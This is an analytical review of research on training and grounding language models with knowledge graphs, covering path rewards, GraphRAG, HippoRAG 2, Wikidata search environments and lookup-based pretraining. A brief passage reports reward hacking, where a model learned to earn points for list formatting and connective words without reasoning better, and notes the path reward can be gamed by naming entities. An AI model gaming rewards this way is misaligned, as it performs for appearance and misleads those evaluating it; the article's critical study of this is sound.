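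| Path tokens in the reasoning | Path reward | Total if right | Total if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0.10 | −1.00 |
| 5 of 8 | 1.05 | 1.15 | 0.05 |
| 8 of 8 | 1.50 | 1.60 | 0.50 |

A wrong answer that mentions everything on the path therefore earns more than a right answer that mentions nothing on it. How much this matters depends on how training uses the rewards. The method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model make several attempts at each question and gives each attempt an advantage

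Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean reward of the group and σ its standard deviation. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. Kansal and Jha used only two attempts per question. If their rewards are a and b, with a larger than b, then μ = (a + b)/2 and σ = (a − b)/2, so the advantages are always +1 and −1. The size of the gap has no effect, only which attempt scored higher. When one answer is right and the other wrong, the right one usually wins, because the answer alone makes a difference of 1.1. The path reward mostly decides between two right answers or two wrong ones.

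The researchers also tried other rewards. Rewarding reasoning that resembled Gemini's explanation mainly taught the model to copy the style. Another reward gave points for numbered lists and words such as "first" and "therefore", and the model learned to earn these points without reasoning better.

### What the reward added

Kansal and Jha compared the finished model with one fine-tuned on all 24,660 exercises without reinforcement learning. On the 3,675 questions of ICD-Bench, the fine-tuned model answered 75.95 percent correctly, and the finished model, trained with the reward, answered 83.62 percent. Neither model had trained on paths longer than three hops, yet the finished model scored 7.5 points higher than the other on four-hop questions and 11.1 points higher on five-hop questions. It answered 89.33 percent of the five-hop questions correctly, its best result at any length. There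 were only 225 such questions, so that score has a margin of error of about 4 points.

On the hardest questions, the 14-billion-parameter model with majority voting also beat QwQ-Med-3, a model more than twice its size, by 59.05 to 49.69 percent. QwQ-Med-3 remained slightly ahead on the easiest questions.

The new model also outscored GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, especially on long paths, where their accuracy levelled off or fell. Both were leading models in late 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. Neither had been trained on questions from this program.

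Runs on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, show how much of the gain came from the path. All versions in the table started with the same fine-tuning.

| Reward used in reinforcement learning | ICD-Bench, percent correct |
|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 70.86 |
| Answer only, with the larger penalty for errors | 79.54 |
| Path only | 79.29 |
| Path, plus 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one | 68.03 |
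| Path, plus the answer reward with the larger penalty | 82.20 |

Rewarding right answers, without checking the path, produced 8.7 of the 11.3 points gained, and adding the path reward produced another 2.7. The graph still supplied the questions and answers, but most of the improvement did not require comparing the model's reasoning with the graph. The strongest evidence for the path reward is that it worked nearly as well as the answer reward when used alone. This evidence is ambiguous, however, because the path usually ends at the entity the question is about, so a model that mentions the path's tokens is often considering the right answer.

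The effect of the path reward also depended heavily on the rest of the set-up. When the researchers combined it with a simple 1-or-0 answer reward, the model scored lower than with fine-tuning alone. When they started from the original Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning, adding the path reward to the answer reward gave a lower score than the answer reward alone at every amount of training they tried. No version without fine-tuning reached the 70.86 percent that fine-tuning alone gave. The researchers conclude that a model must learn the basic facts before reinforcement learning can teach it to combine them.

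The training method may also explain some of the difference. The fine-tuning stage used LoRA, while reinforcement learning changed all of the model's weights. With reinforcement learning limited to the LoRA weights, the 8-billion-parameter model scored only 66.75 percent.

### Testing on the graph used for training

The lessons and the test come from the same graph, and the same models wrote and checked both. A model can therefore improve on ICD-Bench without getting better at medicine, by learning how Gemini writes patient cases and wrong options, or which of several defensible answers matches the graph. A general model such as GPT-5.2 has had no chance to learn these patterns, so its lower score may partly reflect unfamiliarity with the test.

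The researchers made sure that no training exercise uses exactly the same path as a test question, and Dedhia and colleagues also removed exercises whose wording closely matched the test. Kansal and Jha describe a strict separation of paths and entities in their main text, but say in an appendix that they deliberately let test questions share entities and single triples with the training set. Most test questions share at least one triple with it.

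They checked whether this overlap mattered. The model answered 82.0 percent of the questions that shared no triple with the training set, close to its overall score. It scored 78.4 percent on questions that shared a chain of three triples, though these made up only 1 percent of the test, or about 37 questions. Memorised triples therefore do not explain the results. But the questions with new triples were still written by the same author in the same style as the exercises, so this check cannot rule out the other advantages.

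A second check reordered the wrong options and left the right answer in its place. The score fell only from 83.62 to 82.45 percent, so the model was evidently not relying on the order of the wrong options. Because the right answer did not move, the check could not detect a preference for a particular position, such as option B.

Another weakness of the reward is that it counts entity names without checking how the reasoning connects them. If the path runs from diabetes to kidney disease to anaemia, a model that wrote "anaemia causes kidney disease, which causes diabetes" would earn the same path reward as one that got the order right. A model can also earn part of the reward by repeating entity names that appear in the question.

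In one answer that Kansal and Jha print as an example of combining facts, the model follows the path only loosely. The question concerns a 17-year-old girl with Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, whose doctor is considering a drug to rebuild her muscles. The five-hop path passes through brain tumours and the drug hydroxycarbamide before it reaches pregnancy and the steroid oxandrolone. The model mentions neither brain tumours nor hydroxycarbamide. It reasons that the doctor might use anabolic steroids and that these can cause birth defects, which is enough to choose the right option. It also states, wrongly, that a 17-year-old is not yet of childbearing age, and the reward formula does not penalise false statements of this kind. Finding out whether training has taught a model to combine facts requires more controlled tests, with questions that cannot be answered by skipping facts on the path.

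### A second field, from one textbook

UMLS took experts decades to build, and few fields have anything like it. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (Stephen and Jha, 2026) tested whether a graph extracted from a single textbook, *Principles of Neural Science*, could serve the same purpose. Qwen3-14B processed the book in short pieces and extracted triples that used 40 permitted relations. Two other models then checked each triple. The researchers kept the 6,157 triples that both models accepted and discarded the other 1,843. GraphMERT, the small extraction model of Belova and colleagues, generated more triples, which went through the same check. The final graph had 19,755 triples.

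The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on one- and two-hop exercises and used two-hop exercises for reinforcement learning. Their test had 1,000 questions each for three, four and five hops. The table gives the percentage answered correctly.

| Model | 3 hops | 4 hops | 5 hops | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 81.2 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| After fine-tuning | 88.7 | 88.3 | 84.8 | 87.3 |
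| After fine-tuning and the reward | 90.7 | 89.9 | 88.0 | 89.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.9 | 85.2 | 82.2 | 84.8 |

The study reproduces the main Princeton finding in another field. A small model trained on short paths does well on longer ones from the same graph, and beats a much larger general model on them. The study also shows that experts need not build the graph. However, the reward added only 2.2 points on average, much less than in medicine. Stephen and Jha emphasise that it added most on five-hop questions, at 3.2 points against 2.0 on three-hop ones, but with 1,000 questions of each length, that difference could easily be due to chance. They did not test a version that rewarded only the answer, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from rewarding the path.

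They did fix one fault in the reward, which was that a wrong answer could earn points by mentioning the path. A right answer now scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, and only right answers receive the path reward, which is at most 0.8. In the earlier example with five of eight tokens, the path reward would be 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.3 = 0.8, so the total would be 1.8 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Long answers also lose points, because a model could otherwise ramble until it happened to mention the right entities.

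The new reward still counts names, so one would expect the model to sometimes name the right entities but give the wrong relation. Stephen and Jha report such cases, including one in which the model described an influence as inhibitory when it was only modulatory. The model also confused similar entities, such as the upper and lower parts of the striatum, and followed the wrong link at nodes that had many. They did not count how often each error occurred.

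Stephen and Jha's own example of reasoning that follows the graph is unconvincing. The path leads from a type of small neuron through the cerebellum to the control of movement. The model reaches the right answer by eliminating the other options, and its reasoning never mentions the neurons or the cerebellum. Stephen and Jha describe this reasoning as following the path implicitly.

### Exams that other people wrote

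Exams compiled independently of the graph are a better test of whether such training improves a model's command of a field. Neither of the two studies of the path reward reports one. Dedhia and colleagues did give QwQ-Med-3 four established medical tests, with these results in percent:

| Exam | QwQ-32B | QwQ-Med-3 |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US medical licensing questions) | 85.62 | 82.72 |
| PubMedQA (questions on research abstracts) | 71.00 | 76.00 |
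| MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) | 69.26 | 71.03 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 90.46 | 90.64 |

The scores went up on two exams, barely changed on one and fell on MedQA. When both models used majority voting, the gain on PubMedQA almost disappeared too, at 78.19 against 78.02 percent. None of the exams showed a gain close to the 10 points or more on ICD-Bench. Dedhia and colleagues reply that these exams mostly test recall, while their training teaches reasoning. This may be true of some of the questions, but MedQA consists largely of patient cases like those in ICD-Bench, so the decline there is hard to explain this way.

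*KARMA* (Choi, Jeong and Park, 2026) reports much larger gains on outside exams with a different method. A program finds all the paths that connect two given entities through the same sequence of relations. For example, several paths run from the internal carotid artery through migraine, a drug and the gene HTR2A to a signalling pathway in cells, differing only in the drug. The program scores each path by adding up how often each of its intermediate entities occurs among all the paths found. If migraine occurs in 12 of them, the drug ergotamine in 5 and HTR2A in 9, the path through all three scores 26. The program labels the highest-scoring path as preferred and several others as rejected, then writes them all out with the same template.

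The sentences are identical except for a few names, so training concentrates on those. For a name e, let r(e) be the amount by which training has raised its average log-probability per token. For each preferred name e⁺ and rejected name e⁻ in the same position, the main part of the loss is

(r(e⁺) − r(e⁻) − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.1, the loss is smallest when the preferred name has gained 5 more than the rejected one. Two other terms keep the preferred names and the shared wording probable.

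A rejected path may still be true. The rejected drugs in the migraine example, including cyproheptadine, are also linked to migraine and HTR2A in the graph. Choi and colleagues treat the ranking as a guide to which path has more support. GPT-4 judged 10,000 sets of paths without seeing the ranking and chose the same path in 74.8 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent by chance.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on a million such sets in each field. The table gives its accuracy, in percent, without access to the graph. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, usually with ten options per question, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions with four options each.

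| Exam | Original model | Fine-tuned on other data | Fine-tuned on the preferred sentences | KARMA with random paths | KARMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 36.2 | 43.4 | 27.3 | 38.1 | 54.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, biology | 23.0 | 32.4 | 29.2 | 33.8 | 53.2 |
| GPQA, biology | 70.0 | 53.3 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Pro, chemistry | 14.8 | 17.8 | 12.6 | not reported | 19.5 |
| GPQA, chemistry | 16.1 | 17.2 | 17.2 | not reported | 20.4 |

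The gains on MedQA and MMLU-Pro biology are large. Ordinary fine-tuning on KARMA's preferred sentences lowered the MedQA score, so the sentences were not useful in themselves. Choosing paths at random removed most of the benefit, which suggests that the selection of paths matters. On GPQA biology, every kind of training lowered the score, but the reported scores are all multiples of one thirtieth, so the set of questions was probably very small.

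The biology and medicine results are probably too favourable to KARMA. Choi and colleagues tried 27 settings of the loss weights, chose the one with the best average on MedQA, PubMedQA and MMLU-Pro biology, and then reported results on the same exams. MMLU-Pro biology scores ranged from 4.8 to 60.4 percent depending on the setting. The lowest score is worse than guessing, so some settings probably left the model unable to give an answer that the scoring program could read. The tests also cut answers off at 512 tokens, so a model that learned to answer more briefly could gain points without knowing more or reasoning better.

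The chemistry results avoid this problem because the researchers kept the settings they had chosen on biology and medicine. KARMA raised the score on MMLU's chemistry questions from 50.0 to 63.0 percent. On the two harder chemistry exams in the table, it gained only 4 to 5 points, and the GPQA score is still below the 25 percent expected from guessing. The nodes of the chemistry graph are research papers and its links are citations, so the graph contains no chemical facts and a path through it doesn't trace a chain of reasoning about chemistry.

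## The case for looking facts up in a graph instead of memorising them

Supporters of lookup think that most facts do not belong in a model's weights, partly because facts change. After a mayor loses an election, for example, a model trained earlier still names the old mayor. *From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) explains the drawbacks of the usual remedies. Further training on new text is expensive and can make a model forget what it learned earlier. Model editing, which alters selected weights to replace one fact, has little effect on related facts that should change with it.

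With a graph, a program works out each answer from the current triples, so correcting one fact also corrects the answers that depend on it. If historians discovered that Dante was born in Bologna rather than Florence, an editor would change one triple, and the answer to "Which region's capital is the birthplace of whoever wrote the Divine Comedy?" would change from Tuscany to Emilia-Romagna.

Chenene, Rosas-Hinostroza and colleagues note in *Wikidata Search Traces* (2026) that a model's memory is least reliable for less prominent entities, and that a model answering from memory doesn't show where its answer comes from. A Wikidata statement can include a reference that a reader can follow. Few people can write the structured queries needed to combine statements, but a language model that consults the graph would let them use it in ordinary language.

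Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, also argue that keeping facts in a database gives developers control over which ones a model can use. A restaurant chain's customer service program doesn't need to answer questions about prescription medicine or property law, but ordinary pretraining mixes such knowledge with the ability to use language. With a database, the chain can choose which facts to include, and a question outside that scope produces a failed lookup that a program can detect.

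Lookup works only if the graph contains the fact, the search finds it, and the model uses it instead of what it memorised. A false triple also produces a false answer, although someone can trace the error and fix it.

### Querying and walking through an existing graph

The standard language for querying graphs such as Wikidata is SPARQL. Simplified by using names in place of Wikidata's codes, a query for the three-hop question about the Divine Comedy is:

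```
SELECT ?region WHERE {
  Divine_Comedy   author           ?person .
  ?person         place_of_birth   ?city .
  ?city           capital_of       ?region .
}
```

Words that begin with a question mark are unknowns. The database returns every region for which all three lines are true together.

A language model can write such a query, but it has to choose the right entities and relations, and the right direction for each relation. Chenene and colleagues consider this approach fragile when a question describes things without naming them, such as a race at a certain type of venue. The model then has to find out which entities the question is about before it can write the query.

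Alternatively, the model can write only a plan, as in Reasoning on Graphs, a 2024 system by Luo and colleagues. The plan is a relation path, which *Reward on Path* (Gao, Lei and colleagues, 2026) defines as a sequence of relations z = (r₁, …, r_l). A program starts from an entity e in the question, follows the relations in order, and collects the set E_z(e) of entities it reaches. From the Divine Comedy, the path (author, place of birth, capital of) leads to Tuscany. If the graph also holds the undated triple (Florence, capital of, Kingdom of Italy), the path leads to the Kingdom of Italy too, and the language model receives both answers and has to choose between them.

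Think-on-Graph, a system by Sun and colleagues, instead walks through the graph one step at a time. At each step, the program gives the model the relations and entities around its current position, and the model selects where to go next. This takes more calls to the model than a plan does, but the model can base each step on links that exist and change course.

Training a model to write good plans is difficult because question sets rarely include the correct path. Researchers often count every path that reaches the right answer as correct, which can reward bad reasoning. In an example from Gao and colleagues, the paths "nationality" and "sibling, then nationality" both reach the right answer because the siblings come from the same country, but only one matches the relations in the question.

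Their method trains a small scoring model to tell such paths apart. It groups the paths that reach the same answer and requires only that the group as a whole scores well, so a misleading path in the group need not receive a high score. It also penalises each path according to the share of wrong entities it brings back:

ξ_z = 1 − |E_z(e) ∩ A| / |E_z(e)|

Here A is the set of correct answers. If only Tuscany is correct, the path that returns both Tuscany and the Kingdom of Italy has a penalty weight of 1/2. The scores then guide the training of the model that writes the paths. Gao and colleagues report F-scores at least 2.6 percent higher than those of methods that treat every successful path as correct.

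### GraphRAG: summaries of a document collection

In a second group of methods, a language model first builds the graph from documents. *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known example, Microsoft's GraphRAG, whose name many people now use for the whole group. GraphRAG is meant to answer questions about an entire collection, such as "What are the main themes in the dataset?" Ordinary retrieval looks for passages similar to the question, but no single passage is likely to list the themes of the whole collection.

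The system prepares the collection in five steps:

1. It divides the documents into chunks of about 600 tokens.
2. A language model lists the important entities in each chunk and the relationships between them, with a short description of each. It can also extract factual claims about the entities.
3. The program merges entities that have exactly the same name and combines their descriptions. A relationship that several chunks mention gets a higher weight.
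4. An algorithm called Leiden divides the graph into communities, which are groups of nodes with many links among themselves. It then divides each community into smaller ones until no further division is possible.
5. The language model writes a report on every community, starting with the smallest. If the details of a larger community do not fit into the prompt, the reports on its parts replace them.

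When a user asks a question, the program shuffles the reports from one level of the hierarchy and divides them into batches. The language model writes a partial answer from each batch and rates that answer's helpfulness from 0 to 100. The program discards answers rated 0 and puts the most helpful ones into a final prompt. The model then uses this prompt to write the full answer.

The relationships in this graph are short descriptions instead of labels from a fixed list, so they can include details that a bare triple leaves out. In an example about an invented chip company, the description of one link includes the period when Quantum Systems owned NeoChip, from 2016 until NeoChip went public.

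Edge and colleagues tested GraphRAG on about a million tokens of podcast transcripts. Building the index with GPT-4 Turbo took 281 minutes and produced a graph of 8,564 nodes and 20,691 links. The top level had only 34 reports, totalling about 27,000 tokens, so answering a question from them used less than 3 percent as many tokens as the full transcripts contain. Another language model judged GraphRAG's answers to be more comprehensive than those from ordinary retrieval, though less direct.

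The reports make facts harder to correct, and easy correction is one of the main attractions of lookup. Someone who fixes an error in a document must also have the program rewrite every report that repeats the error. Matching entities by exact name is another weakness, because it merges different entities that share a name, such as the two Florences. It can also give one entity two nodes, though Edge and colleagues say this does little harm because both nodes usually end up in the same community.

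### HippoRAG 2: finding passages by spreading out from the question

HippoRAG 2, a system by Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, uses a graph to find original passages rather than to write summaries. It is for questions whose evidence is spread over several documents, such as "What county is Erik Hort's birthplace a part of?" One passage says that Hort was born in Montebello, New York, and another says that Montebello is in Rockland County. Dense retrieval, which compares numerical representations of the question and each passage, easily finds the first passage, but the second is harder to find because the question does not mention Montebello.

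To build the graph, a language model extracts triples from every passage without a fixed list of relations. Each triple's subject and object become phrase nodes, and the program links phrases with very similar meanings. Each passage is also a node, linked to every phrase that came from it.

The system compares the whole question with the triples and keeps the five closest. A language model then removes the irrelevant ones. If any remain, the system takes up to five phrases from them as starting points and ranks the passages with Personalized PageRank, a variant of the algorithm that Google first used to rank web pages. If none remain, it uses dense retrieval instead.

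The algorithm can be pictured as a long random walk. At each step, the walker follows a random link with probability d, or jumps back to a starting point with probability 1 − d. A node's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run. *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) gives this interpretation for the case of a single starting node. In general, the score π of a node v satisfies

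π(v) = (1 − d) s(v) + d Σᵤ π(u) w(u, v) / W(u)

Here s(v) is the share of jumps that go to v, w(u, v) is the weight of the link between u and v, and W(u) is the total weight of u's links. A node therefore scores highly if it is a starting point or is linked to high-scoring nodes.

The graph for a simplified version of the Hort question has five nodes. Three are phrases (Erik Hort, Montebello and Rockland County) and two are passages (one about Hort, one about Montebello). The triples link Erik Hort to Montebello and Montebello to Rockland County. The passage about Hort is linked to Erik Hort and Montebello, and the passage about Montebello is linked to Montebello and Rockland County. All links have the same weight, d is 0.5, and the jumps go to Erik Hort and Montebello equally often.

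The calculation begins with a score of 0.5 for each starting point and applies the formula repeatedly. In the first round, Montebello gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 from jumps. Erik Hort has two links, so it passes half of its score to Montebello, which adds 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. Montebello's new score is 0.375. The scores soon settle:

| Node | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erik Hort | 0.500 | 0.313 | 0.344 | 0.333 |
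| Montebello | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.406 | 0.400 |
| Rockland County | 0 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.067 |
| Passage about Hort | 0 | 0.188 | 0.125 | 0.133 |
| Passage about Montebello | 0 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.067 |

The passage about Montebello gets a score above zero even though the village's name does not appear in the question. A passage about Horton Park in Minnesota, which has no link to any of these nodes, would score zero.

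The full system also uses every passage as a weak starting point. A passage's share of the jumps depends on its similarity to the question, multiplied by 0.05. This lets in some irrelevant material. When Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues ran the Hort question, the Horton Park passage came second and the Montebello passage third. Third place was good enough because the language model receives several passages. Dense retrieval alone did not rank the Montebello passage in its top three.

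Starting from triples improves retrieval considerably. The original *HippoRAG* (2024) also used Personalized PageRank, but it started from the names in the question. On three sets of multi-hop questions, HippoRAG 2 placed an average of 87.1 percent of the necessary passages in its top five, compared with 74.6 percent when it started from names. Removing the passage nodes lowered the figure to 81.0 percent, while removing the language model's filter lowered it only to 86.4 percent.

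The filter also causes some of the failures. The researchers examined 100 questions for which the system had missed at least one necessary passage. Before filtering, 7 of these questions had no phrase from the necessary passages; after filtering, 26 had none. In half of the 100 cases, at least half of the starting phrases appeared in the right documents, but the walk still failed to bring all the necessary passages into the top five.

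Building HippoRAG 2's graph is fairly cheap. GPT-4o mini processed 11,656 passages for less than 2 dollars, and the method used far fewer tokens than GraphRAG. HippoRAG 2 also makes facts easier to correct, since changing one document affects only that document's passages, triples and links.

### Questions from a graph as training for search

In agentic search, a model looks things up in several rounds and decides after each one what to look for next. Training it to do this requires questions that a single search cannot answer, which are slow to write by hand. A graph can supply many such questions, along with their answers.

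DeepDive, which Lu and colleagues presented in 2025, uses a knowledge graph to train agents that search the web. According to Chenene and colleagues, it builds questions from paths through the graph. A language model chooses each next node and obscures details that would identify the entities. "Dante Alighieri" might become "a poet exiled by his native city", so the agent has to work out who he is before continuing. DeepDive then trains the agent with reinforcement learning over several rounds of searching. WebSailor, also from 2025, likewise explores a graph and obscures information to make its questions harder.

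Chenene and colleagues argue that when an agent must answer a question from the open web, it is hard to confirm that the question has only one answer and that every clue is necessary. They therefore make questions to be answered by searching a fixed copy of Wikidata, so that a program can check both conditions. The copy dates from February 2026 and has about 48 million entities and 262 million links between them.

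The method makes a question harder by replacing a named entity with a description of it. One example starts as a question about which race in the 1986 Formula One championship was held at Circuit de Monaco. For a relation p and a set of entities S, let R_p(S) be the set of all entities that have relation p to some member of S. The answer set is then

T = R_location({Circuit de Monaco}) ∩ R_part of({1986 championship})

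The program next replaces the circuit's name with two conditions, that the venue is a street circuit and that its sport is auto racing:

V = R_instance of({street circuit}) ∩ R_sport({auto racing})

T = R_location(V) ∩ R_part of({1986 championship})

The question now asks for a race at a venue it does not name. The program can then hide the championship behind another description. A language model chooses which entity to hide and which conditions to use, but only from options that have passed two checks. The full set of conditions must leave exactly one answer, and removing any one of the new conditions must allow at least one other answer. The program expands each question three to ten times, and another model then writes it in ordinary language.

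The checks apply only to the copy of Wikidata. In reality, the 1986 championship also had races on street circuits in Detroit and Adelaide, so the description above has a single answer only if Wikidata omits some facts about those races or records them differently. An agent that found the Detroit race by other means would be marked wrong.

The released dataset has 10,235 traces, which are records of a model solving a question step by step. Only 672 are for multi-hop questions. The other 9,563 are for questions about one named entity, and half or more of those took a single turn. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite produced the traces using clues from the graph, and the researchers kept those that ended in the right answer and removed the clues before publication. The traces therefore show unusually direct routes, with few of the dead ends a model would meet without clues. Every question also has an answer,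 so the dataset offers no practice in recognising when the graph lacks one, which is an important skill because Wikidata is so incomplete.

Nobody has yet reported training a model on these traces, though Chenene and colleagues plan to fine-tune an open model with about 12 billion parameters. So far they have tested only the search environment in which Gemini produced the traces. Normally, a program adds the result of every lookup to the model's conversation, and one step from a well-connected node can return thousands of entries. In the new environment, the model writes Python code that calls the same 13 lookup functions, stores the results in variables and prints only what the model needs to read. It can also pass selected results to a separate language model call for interpretation.

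The test had 50 questions about single entities and 50 multi-hop questions. The table gives the number of correct answers, the number of multi-hop runs in which a lookup involved the entity the question described, and the average number of lookups per multi-hop run.

| Model and environment | Single-entity | Multi-hop | Total | Runs that reached the entity | Lookups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna, direct lookups | 40 | 9 | 49 | 17 | 13 |
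| gpt-6-luna, Python | 42 | 19 | 61 | 35 | 15,575 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, direct lookups | 40 | 20 | 60 | 27 | 45 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, Python | 46 | 28 | 74 | 39 | 620 |

Both models improved without any training. They reached the right entity more often, but once there, they answered correctly at about the same rate as before. The environment evidently helped them search further rather than interpret what they found. In a typical multi-hop run, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna made about a thousand times as many lookups but processed only 15 percent more tokens. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that runs on a single graphics processor, had the best score.

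These results are promising but come from a small test. Because the number of lookups differed so much, it is unclear how much of the gain came from better handling of results and how much from searching more. Part of Qwen's gain may also have a technical cause, since eight of its multi-hop runs with direct lookups ended in an empty reply, while it left one question unanswered in the Python environment. The main evaluation has no run without the graph, so it does not show how many questions the models could have answered from memory.

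### Models that learn to look facts up from the start

A model that learns to search after pretraining already has many facts in its weights, and these may conflict with what it finds. Zhao and colleagues try to prevent this by teaching the model during pretraining to look facts up. They call the result a Limited Memory Language Model (LMLM).

The training text has to show the model when to look something up. GPT-4o marked the facts in 1,000 documents. The team removed the worst tenth of these examples and used the others to train a smaller model, which marked the remaining documents. A marked sentence contains a lookup just before the fact it states. For example, "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" becomes "Napoleon was born on [Napoleon, birth date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769", where the brackets represent special markers. The same process produced the database, which contains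 54.6 million triples from about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text.

Training uses the normal text-prediction loss, with one change:

L = −Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The factor mₜ is 0 for the tokens of the returned value and the marker that closes the lookup, and 1 for all other tokens. In the Napoleon example, the model learns to start a lookup and to write "Napoleon" and "birth date", but it is not trained to predict the date inside the brackets. It is trained to predict the date that follows the lookup, but it can copy that date from the brackets. The loss therefore does little to make the model memorise when Napoleon was born.

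When the finished model writes a lookup, a program searches the database for the closest match to the entity and relation. It inserts the value it finds, and the model continues from there.

Zhao and colleagues compared these models with others of the same size and design, trained on the same text without lookups. The FActScore figures are for generated biographies. In the LAMA column, an answer counts as correct if the right word is among the first five the model writes. All figures are percentages.

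| Model | FActScore | LAMA, Wikidata relations | PopQA, rare subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 176 million parameters | 10.1 | 46.3 | 24.6 |
| LMLM, 176 million | 30.6 | 54.1 | 49.6 |
| Ordinary, 382 million | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
| LMLM, 382 million | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
| LMLM, 382 million, database switched off | 12.8 | 38.5 | not reported |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |

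The models with lookups did much better than ordinary ones on all three tests, and about as well on general tests of language understanding. The larger LMLM came close to Llama 2, which has 18 times as many parameters, on two of the three tests and beat it on the third. But an LMLM has its database available during the tests, while the ordinary models have only their weights. The table therefore shows that a small model can learn to use a large store of facts, but not that its weights hold more facts.

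The row with the database switched off is better evidence that the training does what Zhao and colleagues intend. The model then scored 13.5 points below the ordinary one on LAMA, so it had memorised fewer facts. It still completed 38.5 percent of the statements, by guessing or by using facts that remained in its weights. The team also tried marking only some of the facts, starting with those that were hardest for an ordinary model to predict. The more facts they moved into the database, the better the model did on FActScore.

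Deleting a fact is simple if it exists only in the database. Zhao and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, where a model must forget some authors and keep everything else. The model passes if a statistical test cannot distinguish it from one that never learned about the forgotten authors. Deleting the database entries for 5 percent of the data met this standard, with no loss elsewhere. NPO, a leading method that changes the model's weights instead, made the model worse at other questions.

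This is a clear advantage where the law or a customer requires deletion, but it depends on the marking. If the marking model fails to mark a fact, the language model trains on it in the normal way, and no change to the database will remove it. The TOFU result also concerns invented people, whereas information about a real person may appear in many documents and forms.

The triple format turned out to be a limitation, so *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with short pieces of text copied from the documents. The model produces a marker instead of writing out an entity and a relation, and the program uses the model's internal vector at that point as the search query. The vector can reflect everything the model has read so far, and the stored text does not have to fit into three slots. From the same Wikipedia text, this method stored about 240 million facts, compared with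 145 million for a rebuilt version of the triple-based method.

With 360 million parameters, the new model scored 46.5 percent on PopQA, compared with 26.6 for the triple-based model and 16.2 for an ordinary one. On SimpleQA Verified, the scores were 21.2, 5.6 and 0.3 percent. The two lookup models both scored 47.4 percent on LAMA-style statements. The lead on PopQA may be overstated, since Zhao and colleagues had reported about 50 percent for triple-based models of similar size on PopQA questions about rare subjects. Still, the results suggest that the benefit comes from keeping facts outside the weights and does not require a graph.

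Feldman and colleagues also report that a version trained on more web text scored 21.7 percent on SimpleQA Verified, above Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison is uneven because the small model used its database, and the test is meant to measure what models know without looking anything up. With the database switched off, the model scored 0.5 percent.

The new model does not always look something up when it should. Forcing it to do so before answering raised its scores by up to 9.3 points. Most of its remaining errors on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong fact, and it rarely misused a fact it had retrieved. Neither team has trained a lookup model with more than 400 million parameters from scratch, so it is unknown whether the approach would help a model large enough to memorise many of these facts.

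## How many facts training can store, and at what cost

A model that could learn a whole graph in a few passes would need a database mainly for facts that change or that someone may want deleted. If each fact takes hundreds of mentions and a lot of space in the weights, lookup is better for most of a graph like Wikidata. The dispute between the two camps therefore depends partly on how many mentions and how much space a fact needs, which researchers can measure.

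### Training on nothing but triples

Ordinary training text makes such measurements difficult because nobody knows exactly which facts it contains. A model that gives a wrong birthplace may never have been trained on the right one, may have failed to retain it, or may have learned an error in the text. To separate these cases, Hron, Culp and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models from scratch only on triples from Google's own knowledge graph (*Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, 2024). The models had between 3.15 million and 1.61 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

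Each triple became a short string, with special markers before the subject, the relation and the object. About 20 triples fitted into the 256 tokens a model read at once. To test a model, the researchers gave it a subject and a relation and let it write the object. They counted an answer as a hallucination if the training set had no such object for that subject and relation. For facts seen in training, this narrow definition covers only failures to remember something the model had read word for word.

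The full graph had about 556 million triples, but most results come from samples of 6.5 million (called 1 percent of the data) and 65 million (10 percent). The models trained for up to 200 passes through the smaller sample and up to 20 through the larger.

Larger models and longer training both reduced the errors, but the largest and longest-trained model still answered falsely for about 5 percent of the facts in the smaller sample, all of which it had seen many times. That rate is for temperature 1, where the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. At temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token, the error rate fell to about 1.5 percent. However, many subjects have several correct objects, such as the tracks on an album, and the model names fewer of them at a low temperature.

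A model needed at least 20 passes over the training data to come close to its lowest error rate, whereas developers usually train on ordinary text for one or a few passes. The best models were also about ten times as large as the usual rule for efficient training recommends for that amount of text.

No model got its error rate below 50 percent on facts left out of training. A model cannot work out a date of birth or the name of a song from other triples, so it can only guess those it has not memorised. Training for 20 passes or more eventually made the models worse on these unseen facts. The extra memorisation seems to have weakened whatever ability they had to infer one fact from another.

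### Why a triple is harder to learn than a sentence on the web

In this experiment, a larger sample of the graph produced a worse language model if the model's size and the number of passes stayed the same, whereas more text usually produces a better one. Hron and colleagues attribute this to two properties of triples. First, learning that Dante was born in Florence does very little to help a model learn where somebody else was born, so each new triple is mostly one more fact to memorize. Second, each triple occurs only once per pass. Ordinary text repeats well-known facts in many documents, and its grammar and stock phrases recur everywhere, so much of what a model learns from one page helps it predict the next.

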